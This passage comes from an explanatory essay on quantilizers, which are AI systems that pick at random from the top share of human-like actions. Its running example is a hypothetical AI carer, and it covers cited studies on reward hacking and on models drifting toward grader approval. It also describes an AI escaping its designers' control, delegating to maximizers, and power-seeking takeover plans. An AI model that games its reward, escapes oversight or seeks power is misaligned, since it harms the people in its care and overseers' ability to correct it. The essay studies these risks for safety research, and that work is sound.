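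The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply to each prompt, because no later situation depends on the reply. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once developers trained language models over whole conversations or with tools. An AI carer would also face situations that depend on its earlier choices, since what it does on Monday affects the man it meets on Tuesday.

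Their best penalty uses the *χ² divergence*, which is the average probability ratio under the new policy, minus 1. A single choice at q = 0.1 has a χ² divergence of 9. If the score and the real goal have a correlation of r under the starting policy, the improvement on the real goal, in standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) × (improvement in the score − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

If scores follow a bell curve, picking from the top tenth raises the average by about 1.75 standard deviations. The guaranteed improvement is then positive only if r is above about 0.81.

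A limit on χ² divergence is looser than Kosoy's limit on the largest ratio. If human carers let something happen one time in a million, a limit of 10 on the largest ratio allows the AI to let it happen at most 0.001 percent of the time. A limit of 9 on χ² divergence allows 0.3 percent, which is still much stricter than the roughly 20 percent allowed by the equivalent limit on KL divergence.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, went further by training agents against the worst real goal consistent with a given correlation. These agents had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Liu and colleagues also found that agents trained with the earlier method still reached some situations that the starting policy never did, where the correlation doesn't limit how bad things could be. This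 happened because the network estimating the ratios had too little training, and training it for longer greatly reduced the problem. The network may still miss very rare situations, which for an AI carer could include the worst ones, and Liu and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

### Moderate steps out of the human range

One participant in the LessWrong discussion about cutting off the top of the ranking thought losing the guarantee might not be all bad. A hundred actions in a row at the 99th percentile soon lead beyond anything humans have done, but an AI has to go there if it is to cure cancer. The participant thought moderation at every step might then bring benefits that nobody understands yet. Taylor also thought quantilizing independent choices is usually not dangerous, and hoped to find a condition on costs that would allow it but rule out the trading example.

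Whether a series of moderate steps has a moderate result depends partly on how far into the future the score measures their effects. Suppose a chess player chooses every move at random from the best tenth of what club players would do, as ranked by a powerful program. Each move is one that a club player might make, but this player would probably beat every club player, because the program ranks moves by where they lead. Similarly, an AI carer whose score forecast the man's well-being a year ahead could carry out a plan that no human carer could, using only ordinary acts. This is welcome in chess because the program's measure of winning is correct, but the carer's acts would add up to a high score even where the score is wrong about well-being.

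If the score measures only the man's mood today, the AI doesn't choose any step for what it makes possible later. That rules out long schemes, but it doesn't prevent the loss of his cooking, which didn't require the AI to plan ahead.

Moderate steps do compare well with maximizing. A maximizer would put the man into permanent bliss on the first morning. An AI that quantilizes daily at q = 0.1 would take about 1,000 days on average, but it would have a 97 percent chance of doing so within ten years. The delay helps a lot if someone is watching and can stop the AI. With a million people in its care, the first thousand cases would be hard to miss.

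Staying close to human behavior can block improvements as well as harmful changes. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests an agent that instead judges changes in its behavior by their predicted consequences. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent predicts how it would behave if it learned from that experience and if it didn't. It scores both predictions by its current standards and ignores the experience if learning from it scores lower. In seven simulated tasks, these agents did about as well as agents trained on the real goal.

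An AI carer that worked this way might refuse to learn from a day when sedation made the man seem happy. It would need to start with examples free of such mistakes so that its current standards were sound. The method's guarantee also allows a small loss each time the agent accepts an experience, and those losses could add up over thousands of experiences, as the breakfasts did.

Gradual harm is hard to catch by watching, because no single day looks wrong. Supervisors would do better to compare people in the AI's care with similar people in human care after a month, a year and five years, and count how many in each group still cook, manage their own money and see their friends. That would be a rough version of Kosoy's limit, applied to a short list of conditions people can measure.

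## Quantilizing the output of a quantilizer

So far, the human carers have been a fixed standard, however many choices the AI makes. But developers regularly replace AI systems, and the cheapest training data for the next carer AI would be records of what the current one did. If the next version learns from those records and picks from the top half of the behavior in them, it is quantilizing the output of a quantilizer.

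Suppose each version learns perfectly, uses q = 0.5 and ranks actions by the same score. The first version keeps the top half of human behavior and doubles the probability of everything in it. The second keeps the top half of that, which is the top quarter of human behavior, and doubles the probabilities again. Two rounds at q = 0.5 are therefore the same as one round at q = 0.25. Likewise, n rounds at q are the same as one round at q^n, so the cost bound grows from 1/q to 1/q^n times the base cost.

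In the carer example, the old man's care changes like this:

| Rounds at q = 0.5 | Talking or family visits | Reunion | Sedation | Permanent bliss | Average score | Average hidden cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80% | 16% | 4% | 0.02% | 6.40 | 4 |
| 2 | 60% | 32% | 8% | 0.04% | 7.48 | 8 |
| 4 | 0% | 68% | 32% | 0.16% | 8.32 | 32 |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 9.10 | 1,069 |
| 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.00 | 10,000 |

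One round of quantilizing leaves the man slightly better off than imitation would, but a second leaves him worse off. Each version is at most twice as likely as the previous one to take any given action, so developers who compared each release only with its predecessor would see a rising score and modest changes in behavior.

If every version instead quantilizes over the original human records, q stays at 0.5. Like the first version, the fourteenth sedates the man 4 percent of the time and chooses permanent bliss 0.02 percent of the time. It is also no better than the first, unless the designers have improved the score.

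Changing the score between rounds removes harms that only one score misses, but harms that all the scores miss still become more likely with each round. Suppose the first quantilizer ranks actions by the man's mood and the second by his later approval. The first round doubles the probability of sedation, but the second probably removes sedation altogether. Permanent bliss ranks first both times, so its probability doubles twice.

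### Repeated selection in practice

Engineers deliberately repeat this kind of selection to optimize. In the *cross-entropy method*, a program draws a batch of possible solutions from a distribution, scores them, refits the distribution to the best few percent, and starts again. Apart from the refitting, each round is a quantilizer, and the program repeats the rounds to reach solutions that were very unlikely under the original distribution.

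Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) showed in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* that when scores are noisy, the method favors solutions whose good results are especially good over the solution with the best average score. This matters for a carer AI that learns from its best-rated visits. Suppose a surprise outing delights the old man one time in five and exhausts him the other four, while a quiet chat reliably pleases him a little. The best-rated tenth of visits could consist entirely of outings, so the next version would take him out all the time.

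People also repeat selection without meaning to. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures, and developers can train new models on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyzed this process over many generations in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, a user sees K outputs and is more likely to pick one with a higher reward r, and the next model is trained only on the picks. No output can become more than K times as likely in one round, so K corresponds to 1/q.

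When K is very large, the probability of an output x after t rounds is proportional to

(its original probability) × e^(t × r(x))

Reinforcement learning from human feedback gives the same formula when developers reward a model for pleasing people and penalize it, with weight 1/t, for straying from the original model. Ten rounds of picking favorites therefore have the same effect as training with a tenth of the penalty, even though nobody has specified a reward or decided to weaken a penalty.

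Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the process settles only when all the remaining outputs have the same reward. These are the highest-reward outputs of the original model, in their original proportions. In the carer example, the highest-reward output would be permanent bliss.

They tested this on a generator of small pictures in ten categories, such as airplanes and frogs. In each round the model produced 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the user preferred airplanes, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In another test the user favored the images a classifier identified most confidently. This reward wasn't tied to any category, but the categories still became more and more unequal because some are easier to identify. A carer AI could drift the same way toward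 helping cheerful, talkative people, because their contentment is easier to read.

### How much human data is enough

Developers can slow the drift by mixing human records back in. Suppose a share s of the data for each version comes from the previous AI and the rest from the original human carers. If the AI does something at most r times as often as those carers, the mixture contains it at most (1 − s) + s × r times as often, and quantilizing multiplies this by at most 1/q. When s is smaller than q, the ratio settles at

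(1 − s) / (q − s)

For the old man at q = 0.5, this gives:

| Share of data from the previous AI | Largest ratio to human carers | Sedation | Average hidden cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 2 | 4% | 4 |
| 10% | 2.25 | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 25% | 3 | 6% | 6 |
| 40% | 6 | 12% | 12 |
| 50% or more | No fixed limit | | |

A small share of recycled data does little harm, but the limit disappears once that share reaches q. With three quarters of the data from the previous AI, permanent bliss becomes certain by round 22 instead of round 14. Stronger selection leaves less room for recycled data, so at q = 0.1 the recycled share has to stay below 10 percent, and even a share of 5 percent raises the largest ratio from 10 to 19.

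The same threshold appears in research on image models. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if selected output makes up less than 1/K of each training set. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the analysis to users who disagree with one another. It proves that when real data makes up more than 1 − 1/K of each training set, every starting point leads to the same result, and small changes in people's preferences change that result only slightly. Without real data, a small change in preferences can change the result completely. For instance, if the old man's score ranked sedation just above permanent bliss, the AI would end up sedating everyone by round 6.

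In experiments, less real data than the theory requires has sometimes been enough. When Ferbach and colleagues used a mix of one third selected output and two thirds real images, the ten categories stayed roughly equal. They selected one image in 20. If that means they chose each image from a batch of 20, their theorem only covers mixes with up to 5 percent selected output.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users who gradually come to like whatever the generator shows them, a complication that matters for care. When the generator is trained only on its own selected output, any category with a large enough head start takes over, and users' tastes settle on it too. When simulated users began with a taste for airplanes, airplanes went from about 10 percent of the images to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When they began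 with a taste for cats, cats took over instead. When 90 percent of the training images were real, the categories stayed close to equal proportions in both runs.

Wei and colleagues proved that enough real data always leads to a single outcome. For users as choosy as those in the experiment, however, the theorem requires selected output to make up less than one part in ten billion of the mixture, whereas the experiment used 10 percent. The theorem shows that a safe mixture exists, but developers would have to find the practical limit by testing.

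The choice of real data to add matters as well as the amount. When half the data was drawn evenly from real images, four categories that Wei and colleagues wanted to protect fell to between 6 and 8 percent. When only a third was real but was chosen to contain more of those categories, all four stayed above 8 percent, with a slightly larger trade-off. Designers of a carer AI could likewise add extra records of people sitting and talking with the old man, since repeated selection soon eliminates that behavior.

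Real data is a weaker defense against people who manipulate the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator from deliberately misleading choices. A care company that saved money by sedating residents could similarly mislead a model by rating the quietest visits highly. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) reports that even honest selection can backfire when several models learn from one another's selected output.

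### When carers copy the AI

Designers might avoid recycled data by collecting fresh records of human carers every year. This works only as long as the AI doesn't change how those carers behave.

Suppose carers copy the AI in a tenth of what they do each year, and the AI quantilizes at q = 0.5 over what carers did that year. Human carers start out using sedation 2 percent of the time. After ten years, they use it about 5 percent of the time and the AI uses it about 10 percent. After 20 years, the figures are about 13 and 27 percent. The AI sedates people twice as often as human carers do every year, so supervisors who compared its clients with people in human care would see a constant ratio and might conclude that nothing was changing.

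The best evidence that people pick up habits from AI concerns vocabulary. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examined podcasts and 360,445 academic talks. After ChatGPT's release, speakers used words that it favors, such as "delve", more often than the researchers estimated they otherwise would have. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found that most of the words it examined became more common in unscripted speech, but the increase was moderate. Its conclusion about the cause is cautious, because proving the cause would require following individual speakers for years and recording how much AI text each one reads.

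People don't seem to copy an AI more readily than they copy each other. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026), language learners talked with an AI and a human partner. The AI used more than twice as many words new to the conversation as the human partner, and the learners adopted 9 percent of the AI's new words, compared with 16 percent of the human's. After the researchers adjusted for how much each side had said, the difference was not statistically significant. An AI could still have much more influence than any person, because one system talks to so many people.

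None of these studies measured how people treat one another. Wei and colleagues cite research in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions on the topic they were writing about, which is closer to judgment than word choice is. But a carer who picks up the word "delve" from an AI won't necessarily copy it in sedating people. Some carers would probably refuse to copy an AI that sedated people, and others might copy only its patience. The yearly figure of a tenth is therefore an assumption, and it could be far too high.

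AI can enter written records faster than it changes people's habits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts added to a large medical database in 2024. The use of AI-favored words also rose much more sharply in writing than in speech, which *Model Misalignment and Language Change* attributes largely to people using AI to write. If carers use AI to write their visit notes, a designer who collects "human" records will partly be collecting AI output, even if the carers treat people exactly as before.

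The obvious protection against drift is an archive of human care from before such systems became common, but an archive goes out of date. An AI that learned from a mid-twentieth-century archive would hide cancer diagnoses from patients. Designers could keep the archive as the main source and add new practices only after people had examined and approved them. That would be slow, but people would choose each change rather than letting it happen as a side effect. Designers could also pay for some carers to work without AI, as a comparison group that the AI hasn't influenced.

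### Recursive quantilization

The drift described so far is accidental. In 2018, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, proposed repeating quantilization on purpose and using it to choose goals as well as actions. He called this *recursive quantilization* and developed it further in *Recursive Quantilizers II*.

Ordinary quantilizing requires designers to supply a score and a safe base distribution, and they will get both somewhat wrong. They could have an AI learn better ones, but learning is a search through possible answers, and a search can find answers that only look good, which is the problem quantilizing was meant to reduce. Demski therefore proposes quantilizing that search too, then the search for how to conduct it, and so on at each higher level.

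This is attractive for caretaking because people's standards are often better than their behavior. Most carers who talk over the old man's head would agree that they shouldn't. In *Learning Normativity*, an earlier essay, Demski points out that people's behavior contains a lot of information about their norms, but nobody can learn the norms from behavior alone. Going back to human records every time avoids drift but also preserves every bad habit in them.

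In the new model, the things to choose among are question-answering systems. Someone can ask such a system what to do for the old man, how to score other question-answering systems, or which distribution of systems would be safe to choose from. The procedure works like this:

1. People provide an initial score and an initial distribution of systems that they consider safe.
2. The procedure quantilizes, which gives a new distribution of better systems.
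3. It draws two systems from this distribution independently, takes a score from one and a safe distribution from the other, and quantilizes again.
4. It repeats this until another round changes nothing.

Because the draws are independent, no system judges itself. The initial score can also be quite literal, with later scores depending more on subtle cues. If the old man tells the AI "I'm fine, don't trouble yourself", the initial score might treat him as satisfied, while a later one might also depend on his tone and the three days since anyone visited. People can also mark a system's reasoning as bad even when its answer is good.

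The full procedure would require unlimited computing power, so Demski's practical version trains an approximation that needs less of it after each round. He modeled this version on iterated amplification, Christiano's scheme for building up an AI's abilities in stages. There, a person makes the final decisions at every stage with help from the AI built so far. Recursive quantilization lets the systems improve on how people reason. This may make them more capable, but it removes the person from the middle of the process.

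Demski names serious problems with the idea and suspects that quantilizers may be the wrong starting point. Each round can multiply the probability of catastrophe by 1/q again, until there is no bound at all. He thinks this might be avoided if each round produced systems so much better at recognizing catastrophes that it added far less risk than the round before. If the first round added a risk of 1 percent and every later round added half as much as the last, the total would never reach 2 percent. But Demski doesn't know how to show that the added risk would fall fast enough.

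The random draws are another danger. One unlucky draw of a poor score can lead to a poor system, which then supplies the score or the distribution for the next round, and nothing outside the process corrects the error. Demski describes this in terms of basins of attraction, as with rain that flows to different seas depending on which side of a ridge it falls. Systems that begin close enough to human values might correct their own mistakes and improve. But many other sets of values are just as consistent, and a process that strays into one of them will refine that one instead. Finding a system in the right basin would take a lot of selection, possibly more than the cost bound allows. Reaching that basin would then depend mostly on the initial safe distribution, which nobody knows how to write.

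A system that has been through only part of the process may also stop listening to people when it is sure they are wrong. This is especially worrying in care because people often fail in a similar way. An AI that has concluded that the old man's refusals are symptoms of depression can interpret every further refusal as more evidence of depression.

One repair suggested in the discussion under the post is to sample only small modifications of a system that people already trust. Random small changes would then only need to be mostly harmless. Yet a small change can have large effects later, for example if it leaves a system's own values alone but makes it approve a successor with different ones. Another suggestion is a stopping rule that requires each round to beat all earlier systems and perhaps halve the estimated chance of catastrophe. The estimate comes from the systems themselves, so one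 bad estimate could defeat the rule.

A more modest repair would let the AI use what it has learned only in situations on an approved list, and have it fall back on a safe default everywhere else. For the old man, the default could be the original human records. People would extend the list as they gained experience. This seems the most practical of the repairs because it still works if the AI judges its own safety poorly.

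### Handing the job to a maximizer

Restraining an AI does little good if it builds or hires another AI that has no restraint. Armstrong made this argument about satisficers, which accept any action above a threshold, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A maximizer achieves at least as much of a goal on average as a satisficer would, so a satisficer can turn itself into a maximizer, which may be easier than working out its own plan.

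A comment under the post gives an example of this. An agent on a game show wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, but it gets 10 if it refuses. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for 10, so it expects 9. The satisficer can therefore meet its target only by becoming a maximizer before the game begins. Another commenter noted that an agent able to commit to a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9 without changing itself. It would still behave like a maximizer.

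Arbital's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think as it does in that respect. A satisficer will build another satisficer, but it may just as readily build a maximizer, so it isn't stable. According to *Mild optimization*, a quantilizer is an improvement because it isn't equally willing to build either one.

This protection comes entirely from the base distribution, through the usual limit that the AI can be at most 1/q times as likely as people to take an action. Quantilizing itself doesn't favor cautious helpers. If human carers set up cautious and maximizing helpers equally often, the maximizing ones would probably score higher, and the AI would choose them more often.

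Repeatedly quantilizing a quantilizer's output removes the protection. Suppose one carer in 100,000 would hand every decision about the old man to a program told to make his score as high as possible, and this action ranks above all others. At q = 0.5, the AI does it once in 50,000 cases. After ten rounds of learning from its own output, it does so in about 1 percent of cases, and by round 17 it always does. The program would then put the man into permanent bliss, even though the final version of the AI might never do so itself.

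The figure of one in 100,000 also depends on what counts as a maximizer. *Mild optimization* points out that even a thermostat forces part of the world toward a target, and that an agent has many opportunities to add a little more optimization. Carers set thermostats all the time, and they increasingly ask software to find the best route, price or appointment. If the AI's model groups all of these acts as "set up an automatic system", then setting one up has a high base probability, however powerful the system is. Designers would need to describe such acts by what the new system can do and how hard it optimizes.

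A chain of mild quantilizers can become a strong optimizer. Suppose one AI drafts options for the old man's care from the top tenth of human behavior, and another picks from the top tenth of those drafts by the same score. Each quantilizes at q = 0.1, but together they quantilize at q = 0.01, at which they sedate him 99 percent of the time. A person who picks a favorite from the drafts adds more selection. To keep a three-stage chain at q = 0.1 overall, designers would have to set each stage at about q = 0.46. They would also need to know about every stage, including any that the AI set up itself.

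## Whether an AI with weak kindness would act this way

An AI could quantilize over human care because its designers imposed the rule. It could also escape their control and still help people in a human-like way because its concern for them happens to work that way.

The first case assumes that designers can build the rule and will accept some loss of ability, and that the rule keeps working as the AI gains power. The second case assumes much more. An AI with other main goals would have to keep a weak concern for people, which Christiano and Soares argued about. It would also have to act on that concern by doing roughly what human carers do, instead of searching for the best result. This behavior would have to survive whatever training or self-modification made the AI powerful.

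### Training the rule in

*Explained simply quantilizers* suggests that designers can run a quantilizer without training one, by having a separate program pick from what a language model proposes. But the restraint is then in the program, and an AI that got control of its own computers could stop running it.

The restraint would be more reliable if the AI itself chose to quantilize, but there is no agreed method for training an AI to do that. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes a different restraint, which is to train AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the last. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it were misaligned, it might accept a modest, reliable payment rather than gamble on a rebellion. When a reader brought up quantilizers in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organization behind the proposal,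 one of the two researchers replied that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

The nearest existing method may be *BOND* (2024), which trains a language model so that a single answer from it resembles the best of N answers from the original model. The method estimates an answer's rank by comparing it with several answers sampled from the original. A second network can also learn to estimate the rank, and this worked about as well in a test with N = 8. Someone could probably adapt the method into a quantilizer with q = 1/8 by training the model to give only the top eighth of the original's answers, in their original proportions.

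But this kind of training brings the new model close to its target only on average, so a rare, terrible action could still be a thousand times too likely. Developers also tend to train in several rounds, and *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that measuring each round's changes against the latest model weakens the overall penalty for straying. As with repeated quantilizing, designers would have to keep the original human distribution as the reference in every round.

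Even a rule the AI had learned perfectly in ordinary care might fail once the AI had far more power than any carer in its training. Risk aversion has the same problem, because developers can train it only with small gambles, but it needs to hold when the stakes are astronomical. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* investigates this by making a small model, Qwen3-8B, cautious at low stakes. A comparable test for quantilizing would train a model on everyday visits, then offer it control over a simulated town and measure how often it did things carers almost never do.

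### Ten bits of choice

The loss of ability can be expressed in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A q-quantilizer does about as well as a perfect optimizer that must describe its chosen strategy in log2(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. With q = 0.001, that is about ten bits, enough to pick one item from a list of 1,024.

The argument works in both directions. Suppose that strategies are random strings of bits, and that an optimizer limited to n bits has found the best strategy it can describe. About one random string in 2^n begins with that description, so a quantilizer with q a little below 1/2^n will do at least as well. Conversely, suppose that a quantilizer samples from the top 1/2^n of strategies. An optimizer can go through a numbered list of random strategies until it reaches one in that top fraction. This will probably happen within a small multiple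 of 2^n entries, so that entry's number takes only slightly more than n bits to write down.

Alignment researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found the idea unsatisfying. The main objection to those who see quantilizing as just another such restriction is that their argument assumes a random base distribution. A humanoid robot that sends random commands to its motors nearly always ends up twitching on the floor, so it would need an extremely small q to make coffee. But if people steer the robot with a joystick and make coffee half the time, a quantilizer over their actions with q = 0.25 would do better than they do, because it adds two bits of choice to their skill. It is as if a superintelligence could only choose which of four random variations of the human's behavior takes place.

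The equivalence also covers only results. A program that ranks human-like actions and a superintelligence behind a two-bit channel might perform equally well, but the superintelligence is more likely to look for a way around its channel.

A few bits of selection can improve a carer's help considerably. If the scores of human actions follow a bell curve, the 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 raise the average score by about 1.75 standard deviations, and the ten bits at q = 0.001 raise it by about 3.4. The best of ten ordinary ideas for his afternoon would probably serve the old man well, at least if the score were sound. Ten bits would severely limit an AI that had to design a new drug. But the limit applies to each choice separately, so an AI that quantilizes every day at q = 0.1 has up to about 1,200 bits of choice in a year. That is enough to store a text of 150 characters, which is plenty of room for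 a plan that no carer has ever had.

### Habits from human text

An AI that has escaped its designers has nobody to run the selection program for it, so any human-like restraint must come from its training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to expect some. According to the paper, a language model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text. Later training picks out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it, so people who talk to an AI assistant are dealing with something like a character in a story.

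The shorter version of Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes Claude telling employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Claude was presumably not trained to say this. If its helpfulness also comes from imitating human-like characters, then an AI looking after someone would fall back on what a helpful character would do, such as visiting the person or phoning their daughter.

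There is some evidence that these characters last. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied *persona vectors*, patterns in a model's internal activity that make it act more like a certain character when researchers add them. They looked for vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in the model OLMo-3-7B, and usable ones appeared within the first 0.22 percent of its initial training. Vectors from early in that training still worked on the finished assistant, though they pointed in a noticeably different direction from later ones. Training on people's preferences did most to suppress the evil and sycophantic characters, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers changed little.

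The experiment is encouraging for anyone who hopes that early habits persist, but kindness wasn't one of the four traits, and the evil character persisted too. It also shows only that a finished model can still play a character when someone pushes it to, not how an AI would behave on its own with a great deal of power.

Playing a character also differs from quantilizing. A model that plays one dependable carer imitates a narrower range of behavior than that of carers in general. The persona account includes no cutoff at the top tenth and no limit on how much likelier any action may become. Reinforcement learning is the closest thing to selection, and whether its result resembles quantilizing depends on a dispute that *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) surveys. Some researchers find that reinforcement learning mostly activates ways of reasoning that the original model already had. The trained AI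 would then resemble a quantilizer over human text with some unknown and perhaps tiny q. Others find that long enough training, with periodic resets, leads models to strategies the original never used, in which case human behavior would not limit what the AI does.

### What further training does to them

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Models given further training predicted these responses worse than their original versions did in almost every comparison. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, although the original versions kept getting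 better.

These are small effects, and further training doesn't have to cause them. Centaur, trained on human responses, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments it hadn't seen. But developers who want a capable assistant have little reason to train it that way. Describing a particular person to the model, with details such as age and nationality, hardly helped.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at staying in character. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that models trained on problems with checkable answers perform more consistently across characters, but may play each one less faithfully. In one test, a judge model decided which of two models sounded more like a kindergartener while solving competition mathematics problems. Getting the right answer regardless of character is useful in mathematics, but similar indifference to character would be worrying in a carer, because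 the character is the only source of the carer's restraint.

More troubling evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), which tests whether models learn to pursue the approval of whatever grades them. This is normally hard to tell, because a model that pursues approval behaves the same as one that pursues good work as long as the grader rewards good work. The researchers therefore trained models on invented documents describing grader preferences that conflicted with those of users or developers, then counted how often the models followed each set of preferences.

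They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. The models often sided with the grader, and more so as training went on. The method also worked on a model they had deliberately taught to exploit its reward. That model's average shift toward the grader's preferences was 86 percent, compared with 33 percent for the same model without that training.

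An AI carer with this tendency might keep a kind voice, because graders like one, and still choose its actions by what will score well. The studies of characters and the study of reward-seeking therefore don't contradict each other, since a model's way of talking seems to change slowly under training, while its goals can change a lot.

Training might also strengthen kindness. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) argues that if lasting traits of the assistant character partly cause good behavior, rewarding those traits directly could improve behavior across many kinds of task. This seems plausible, but designers would have to do it on purpose, so it offers little reassurance about an AI that nobody was training to be kind by the time it escaped.

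Yudkowsky and Soares expect human-like concern to fade for another reason. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that picking up values from whatever one encounters is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and tribal life. They also mostly doubt that an AI's motive to do what people mean would survive once the AI began to reflect on and modify itself. A habit of quantilizing looks even more fragile than a goal. If an AI cares about the old man's contentment and notices that it keeps passing over the highest-scoring options, it has an obvious reason to stop quantilizing, unless it also understands that its score might be wrong.

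### The rest of what the AI does

An AI with only a weak concern for people might still optimize hard for their welfare, because how hard an AI pursues a goal is separate from how many resources it gives that goal. An AI that gave a trillionth of its resources to human welfare could still search for the use of that share that produces the most welfare. A small share may even make the bad outcomes more likely, since permanent bliss takes fewer resources to maintain than a town full of friends and relatives.

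Suppose, though, that the AI really does quantilize when it looks after people. The cost bound then covers the actions it chooses in that way and no others. If it pursues its main goals by maximizing, its total expected hidden harm is

harm from care + harm from everything else

and only the first term has a limit. In the carer example, an AI with q = 0.5 does an average of 4 points of hidden harm to the old man through its care. If the same AI diverts his town's water supply to cool its computers, the care is just as good as before, and he has no water.

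The maximizing part of the AI can also determine which situations the caring part responds to. An AI could demolish a man's street to build a power station, then quantilize over the kind things human carers do for people who have just lost their homes. It would stay within the cost bound at every visit, and its behavior toward him would be recognizably kind, but he would still be worse off than if it had never come.

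The bound would protect him only if the AI applied the rule to everything it does that affects people, including where it builds and what it takes. Sparing people might use very little of a superintelligence's resources, so even a weak concern for them could in principle restrain its other goals to this extent. But the concern would have to limit all the AI's plans rather than be one project among many. Learning from human carers doesn't make that likely, since most carers' records contain no decisions about things like power stations.

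### Why most goals favor power

The AI's main goals would matter less if most goals were harmless to people. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a reason to think they aren't, and illustrates it with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values death, the cherry and the apple at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death comes first in only two of the six possible orders, so in the other four an agent that takes the best outcome stays alive.

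The same reasoning applies whenever power gives an agent more options. If the outcomes available with power include n copies of those available without it, then for any set of values, at least n times as many ways of reassigning those values among the outcomes favor having power as favor not having it. This holds even for agents that don't maximize. Turner and Tadepalli prove it for agents that accept anything good enough, agents that pick the worst outcome, and quantilizers. With three equally likely outcomes and q = 0.5, a quantilizer picks its favorite two thirds of the time and its second choice one third. It is more likely to die than to survive only when death is its favorite, which is again the case in two of the six possible preference orders.

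For quantilizers, however, the proof assumes that every available outcome is equally likely in the base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli explain that this is very different from acting at random by comparing driving to a random destination with turning a steering wheel at random. A driver who turns the wheel at random soon lands in a ditch, while reaching a random destination takes fuel, a working car and the ability to get past obstacles.

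A human base distribution is different again. Suppose carers leave the old man in charge of his life 99 percent of the time, take over his money 0.5 percent of the time, and take over his home the other 0.5 percent. The table shows the results for all six ways an AI might rank these outcomes.

| Base distribution | q | Orders in which a takeover is more likely than not | Highest chance of a takeover |
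|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three equally likely | 0.1 | 4 of 6 | 100% |
| Human carers | 0.1 | 0 of 6 | 10% |
| Human carers | 0.015 | 2 of 6 | 67% |
| Human carers | 0.005 | 4 of 6 | 100% |

So a human base distribution changes the conclusion, as long as q is well above the rate at which people seize control. When q falls to about that rate, the theorem's pattern returns.

The risk of a takeover can also return if people are impatient. Suppose one human plan in 100 achieves anything impressive, and a tenth of those plans involve taking control of others. Then one plan in 1,000 is a takeover, and at q = 0.1 the AI has at most a 1 percent chance of choosing one. But if designers kept rerunning the AI until it produced an impressive plan, they would in effect be sampling from only the impressive plans, a tenth of which are takeovers. At q = 0.1, the AI could then choose a takeover every time.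 Quantilizing therefore limits the risk only if harmful plans are rare among the human plans people would actually use.

Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that people will build AIs that seek power. In a later post about the work, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner called the theorems informative about agents that choose by results, but thought the usual worries about maximizing utility were subtly misguided. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems bear on the risk of an existential catastrophe. The theorems concern the proportion of possible goals that favor power. Developers choose and train for particular goals, so that proportion isn't the probability that a given AI will seek power.

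For an AI with weak kindness, the result matters mainly for its other goals. If it pursues those goals by choosing actions for their outcomes, and it has good options, power will probably help it achieve many of them, even if it behaves modestly when caring for the old man.

### Safety criteria instead of chance

Some researchers think random choice is the wrong kind of restraint. They design *aspiration-based* agents, which try to hit a target instead of getting as much as possible. In the simplest version, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number. At each step it picks one action it expects to fall short of the target and one it expects to overshoot, then chooses between them with probabilities that make the average equal the target. If its predictions are correct, this works for any target between the lowest and highest totals it could achieve.

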